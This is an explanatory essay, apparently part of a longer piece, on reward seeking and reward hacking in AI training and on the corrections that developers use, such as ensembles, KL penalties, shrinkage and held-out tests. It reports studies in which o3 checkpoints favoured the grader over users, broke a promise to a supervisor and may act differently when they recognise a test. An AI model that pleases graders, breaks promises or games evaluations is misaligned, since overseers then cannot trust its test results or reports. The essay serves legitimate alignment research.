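Reward seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a well-known game-playing system that steered a boat in circles to collect points. It hacked its reward but had no concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward without hacking. A model that decides not to fake a test result because the grader would probably notice is doing what its designers wanted, but for the wrong reason.

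That makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since a model that wants to help and a model that wants approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, which said that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style.
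2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used the style in question.

If the first copy uses the grader's style more often than the second copy uses that same style, the model is favouring the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers conveyed the preferences through documents because a model given the grader's preference in its instructions may detect that it is being tested. They gave the grader and users opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference tended to attribute it to others too.

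The researchers deliberately trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right party in nearly every test. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later versions weren't just absorbing all the documents more readily.

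A second experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. These are the shares of trials in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

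According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite in each case. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made the model much more honest. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report.

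It is less clear how general this effect is. On two of the four main sets of programming tasks, the increase during o3's training was small or uncertain. Results were also mixed for models that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method and did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. That study was one person's course project, and o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

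Training on more varied tasks could plausibly produce more reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task for 10,000 rounds. A trick that works on one kind of task is rewarded in about 100 rounds, while the habit of thinking about the grader can be useful in all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, finds that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This is a hypothesis from a simplified mathematical model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers a wider family of motives that training could favour in this way, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise.

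Researchers from four organisations have started to make such arguments testable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If it works, a developer could find out whether a model became less honest because dishonest answers scored better, or because dishonesty accompanied another trait that raised the score.

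Manufacturers also respond to the scores that buyers use, for example by picking the rules that make their product look better, but they existed before the buyer started sorting. In reinforcement learning, the optimisation itself can produce the model that responds to the score, and that model may behave differently depending on whether it expects a grader to look. For example, the late version of o3 might keep 91% of its promises in a test it recognised as a test of honesty, but only 13% in a job where it inferred that only the result counted. Repeating the honesty test on new questions would give 91% again, because the error depends on the model recognising what the test rewards.

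## Which corrections work for AI systems?

Most corrections for carbon scores assume a fixed list of products whose errors stay the same however long the buyer searches, but training an AI system changes the options as it goes. Developers have still tried similar corrections, and unlike carbon assessors, they can often measure whether these worked.

### One estimate to choose, another to score

Q-learning is a way to train a system to play games or control machines. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of how much future reward each action leads to in each situation. After it takes an action, receives a reward r and reaches a new situation, it moves its estimate for that action towards

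r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions now available)

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, just as the lowest carbon score is too low. Suppose four actions are each worth 10 points, and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the average excess for m such actions as (m − 1)/(m + 1), or 0.6 points here.

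A contractor makes this mistake once per purchase, but in Q-learning the error spreads, because the inflated value is used to estimate the value of the previous action, then the one before that. If the same error arose at every step of an endless game with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the excess would build up to 0.99 × 0.6/0.01, or about 59 points, for actions worth 10.

Double Q-learning trains two sets of estimates on different experience. One set picks the action and the other estimates its value. If their errors are independent, the second set gives the chosen action its true value on average. When the actions differ in value, the result tends to be lower than the best action's value, because the system sometimes picks an inferior action. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) instead controls the bias by taking the lowest of several estimates for each action.

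Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a simplified version, Double DQN, on 49 Atari games. The standard method overestimated future rewards in all 49, and in two of the worst cases its scores fell when the overestimation began. In Double DQN, the current neural network chooses an action and an older copy estimates that action's value. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

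Double DQN scores a network's choices with an older copy of the network, which still shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two sets of estimates, each scoring the other's choices. This reduced overestimation in 42 of 57 games and improved play in 47, and the overall score was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

These two sets shared most of one network. Giving each its own network removed more of the overestimation and often caused underestimation, but the improvement in play dropped to 23%. When the researchers also gave each network its own store of experience, play became much worse. Making the errors independent worsened play for the same reason that splitting the job-training data in half led to worse choices of site.

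The score in an Atari game is exact, so the only errors are in the system's forecasts of future scores. If the game rewarded the wrong thing, both sets of forecasts would contain the same error, as usually happens with a reward model.

### Asking several reward models

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules: take the mean, subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, or take the lowest score. Here is how they treat three made-up answers:

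| Answer | Five scores | True value | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one, and the two cautious rules don't. All three rules put the third answer first.

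Coste and colleagues repeated the OpenAI experiment on overoptimisation, again treating a large reward model's scores as the true scores, but they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers using either cautious rule, the true score never fell as the number of answers grew, and the ensembles' final scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it on their own.

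The three rules are cases of one formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. If R stands for the reward models' scores of one answer, the cautious score is

−λ × ln(average of exp(−R/λ))

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can make the distribution of scores worse but is penalised by λ for each unit of KL divergence from the original. It approaches the mean score when λ is very large and the lowest score when λ is near zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ.

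A single outlier can make that last version go wrong. For the second answer in the table, the full formula with λ = 1 gives 0.2, while the normal version gives −1.7, which is lower than any of the five scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error of an estimate from five models at 71%, so a developer who relies on it hardly knows the size of the error.

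### Why reward models make the same mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*, where they trained reward models on human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretrained networks that differed only in their random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretrained networks were each used to pick the best of the same 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

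Ensembles of reward models built from different pretrained networks worked best. In one summarising task, summaries chosen using them beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network and 85.3% for single reward models.

Even the best ensembles didn't prevent five kinds of reward hacking:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
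- Summaries roughly doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to get wrong.

A different random seed changes a reward model's starting weights and the order of its training data, but every model in the ensemble learns from the same comparisons, so they can all make the mistake about length described earlier. An ensemble is better at showing uncertainty about close comparisons than about answers very different from its training data, and training pushes the language model towards those answers.

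Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error costs. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation r, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

independent judges. In one test of real models, four judges were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. As with carbon assessors, comparing the judges' scores can't reveal an error that they all share.

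Afrin and Shihab also had five judges pick from 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems. Picking by the plain mean gave a correct attempt for 10% of the problems, compared with about 37% for a perfect judge. Five rules more elaborate than the mean, including both cautious ones, did not do detectably better. Only 3% of the attempts were correct, so small differences would have been hard to detect.

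### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of records, so the system can't correct an overestimate by trying the action. Pessimistic offline learning compares actions by a lower bound on their value, which depends on how much data supports the estimate. Suppose individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 4 points, and one action averages 5 points over 10,000 records while another averages 7 over four. Subtracting two standard errors gives 4.9 for the first and 3 for the second, so the system picks the first.

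*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to best-of-n sampling. The method trains a predictor to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. It then lowers the score of answers on which the predictor does badly, because they are probably unlike the training data. On the same kind of school maths problems, accuracy kept rising as n grew with this method, but rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n.

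Penalising unusual answers can catch an error that every reward model shares, but it gives little protection when the overrated answer looks ordinary, such as a familiar-looking solution with one wrong step. It can also reject good answers because they are new, which *From Curiosity to Caution* reports as a weakness of an earlier pessimistic method. Similarly, a buyer who refuses every insulation board with a vague EPD can reject good new materials.

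*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself cautious through further training. A language model optimised against this reward model did better without the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point.

### The penalty for moving away

That usual penalty is the KL divergence between the trained language model and the one it started from. The developer maximises

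average score − λ × KL divergence

where λ again sets the amount of caution, though here a larger λ means more. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(S/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With λ = 1, an answer that scores three points more than another becomes about 20 times more likely relative to it.

If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the penalty shrinks the real improvement and the error in the same proportion, so the real share of the measured improvement is still the reliability ratio. The penalty is useful when the errors get worse far from the starting model, as probably happened in the OpenAI experiment.

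The penalty can fail completely if the errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that a language model can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no improvement in quality. For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², so about one answer in a million scores above 1,000 purely by error. If training makes the model give such answers 1% of the time, the average score rises by about 20 points. The KL divergence is only 0.08, less than half that of picking the better of two answers. The quality of the other 99% of answers is unchanged.

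If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 5,000, so even a weak penalty would prevent it. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty can raise average quality without limit, as in their theorem on score thresholds.

To find out which case is realistic, the paper tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments), and the larger one also scored 16,000 answers from a chatbot. The scores for the chatbot's answers looked roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail.

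Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best example 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of about 13, more than twice that of picking the best of 1,000 answers, and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These reward models therefore show little sign of the catastrophic case. But light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are independent of quality, and they think the errors probably aren't. Their theorem also proves only that the bad language models exist, and training may not produce them. A developer can rule them out by capping the reward.

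In practice, a penalty works better alongside other corrections. Coste and colleagues found that stopping overoptimisation with a single reward model required a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the true score. With a cautious ensemble of reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss in true score. *GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, applies the penalty only where the reward is uncertain, because penalising every image slows learning and reduces exploration.

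### Stopping early and choosing less greedily

A developer can also stop training before the true score falls. In the earlier illustrative curve, the true score peaks at a distance of 2 from the starting model, and stopping at 1 or 3 would lose a quarter of the possible gain. Finding the peak requires some measure of true quality, but picking the best of many saved versions by that measure reintroduces the optimiser's curse.

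Best-of-n sampling has a similar setting to tune. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising an imperfect score must eventually lower the true reward. Its HedgeTune procedure searches for the amount of selection just before the true reward starts to fall, and did significantly better than standard best-of-n.

Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(b × score). At b = 2, an answer one point ahead of another is 7.4 times as likely to be picked, and at b = 0.5 it is 1.6 times as likely. This can help when the very highest scores belong to bad answers, but it makes the choice worse if the answer with the highest score always has the highest expected quality.

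*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers generated 75 candidate actions at a time and tried four values of b in 60 test cases, with ten repetitions. They call the benefit modest, and no single value was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

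### New graders and new labels

A separate grader can check a trained system, but it may share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used two graders, a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences and a general language model not trained on them. The language model revealed more reward hacking.

Even unrelated graders are an unreliable standard. Afrin and Shihab compared two graders from different model families and found that the graders' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. On the open-ended questions, a developer could reach opposite conclusions depending on which grader they used.

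New human labels are more informative if people judge the system's current output. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model with updated feedback and then optimised the language model again. Overoptimisation tended to fall with each round, but by smaller amounts. Restarting from the original language model each round was reliable but limited how far the optimisation could go. Models restarted from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so a better reward model doesn't necessarily undo behaviour learned from an earlier one.

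*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the old labels instead of collecting new ones. Roughly, if the current model writes a certain kind of answer three times as often as the starting model did, comparisons involving those answers count three times as much. This makes the reward model more accurate on current answers, and the final reward was higher than with standard training. Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of answers that never appear in the old comparisons.

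### Shrinking the winner's score

Few researchers have applied shrinkage or inference on winners directly to AI systems. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) shrinks the baseline in reinforcement learning, which is the typical reward that training subtracts from each answer's reward. One of its runs used a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The method made learning less noisy and improved results on three benchmarks, but it doesn't correct the reward of an overrated answer.

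*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes the test that most closely matches the fifty insulation boards. Language models rewrote their own instructions over several rounds. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current version. The researchers then measured the true improvement on 600 other questions.

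The final instructions chosen using 16 questions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In another test, a newer model started from instructions that were already good. With 16 questions, its scores appeared to rise by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but its real performance changed by −2.2 and 0 points.

Shrinkage worked well for a single round. The model's question-by-question records are enough to estimate the reliability ratio. With 16 questions, the winners' average advantage over the other versions in their round was 5 points too high. After shrinkage, it was within 0.6 points of the truth.

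Over whole runs, shrinkage removed most of the error on average, but the error left for particular tasks and models ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points. All four versions use the same questions and current instructions, so they share an error that comparing them with each other can't reveal.

Shrinkage didn't lead to better choices either. Runs that kept a new version only if its corrected gain was positive ended about 2 points below runs that kept any version with a higher score, though the difference could be chance. Hu and Tang suggest this is because keeping any higher-scoring version is already somewhat cautious by accident. If the current instructions won through luck and score 10 points too high, a new version has to beat that inflated score.

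Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions was a more reliable way to report progress. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, with about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a small improvement, and reducing it enough would take a few hundred questions.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same reporting problem for searches that reuse a benchmark. Hu and Tang say its method relies on held-out questions and a fixed shortlist of candidates.

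### What training does to the assumptions

| Correction | What it needs | Does training break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Independent errors and a correct reward | Partly. New experience helps, but shared networks and data correlate the errors |
| Reward-model ensemble | Errors that differ between models | Yes, as training finds answers that all the models overrate |
| Pessimistic lower bound | Overrated answers that look unusual, and a penalty of about the right size | Partly. Ordinary-looking errors remain |
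| KL penalty or early stopping | Light-tailed errors that stay small near the starting model | Not by itself, but the safe distance is unknown without a check on true quality |
| Tuned best-of-n | A stable set of answers, and some true scores for tuning | No, if the language model stays fixed. Further training means tuning again |
| Retrained reward model | Accurate labels for current answers | Yes, gradually, so developers have to repeat it |
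| Shrinkage | A known error size and no shared errors | Yes, when each round reuses the same questions |
| Fresh test questions | Questions that never influenced a choice, and the same behaviour in tests as in use | Yes, if developers train on the results or the system learns to recognise tests |
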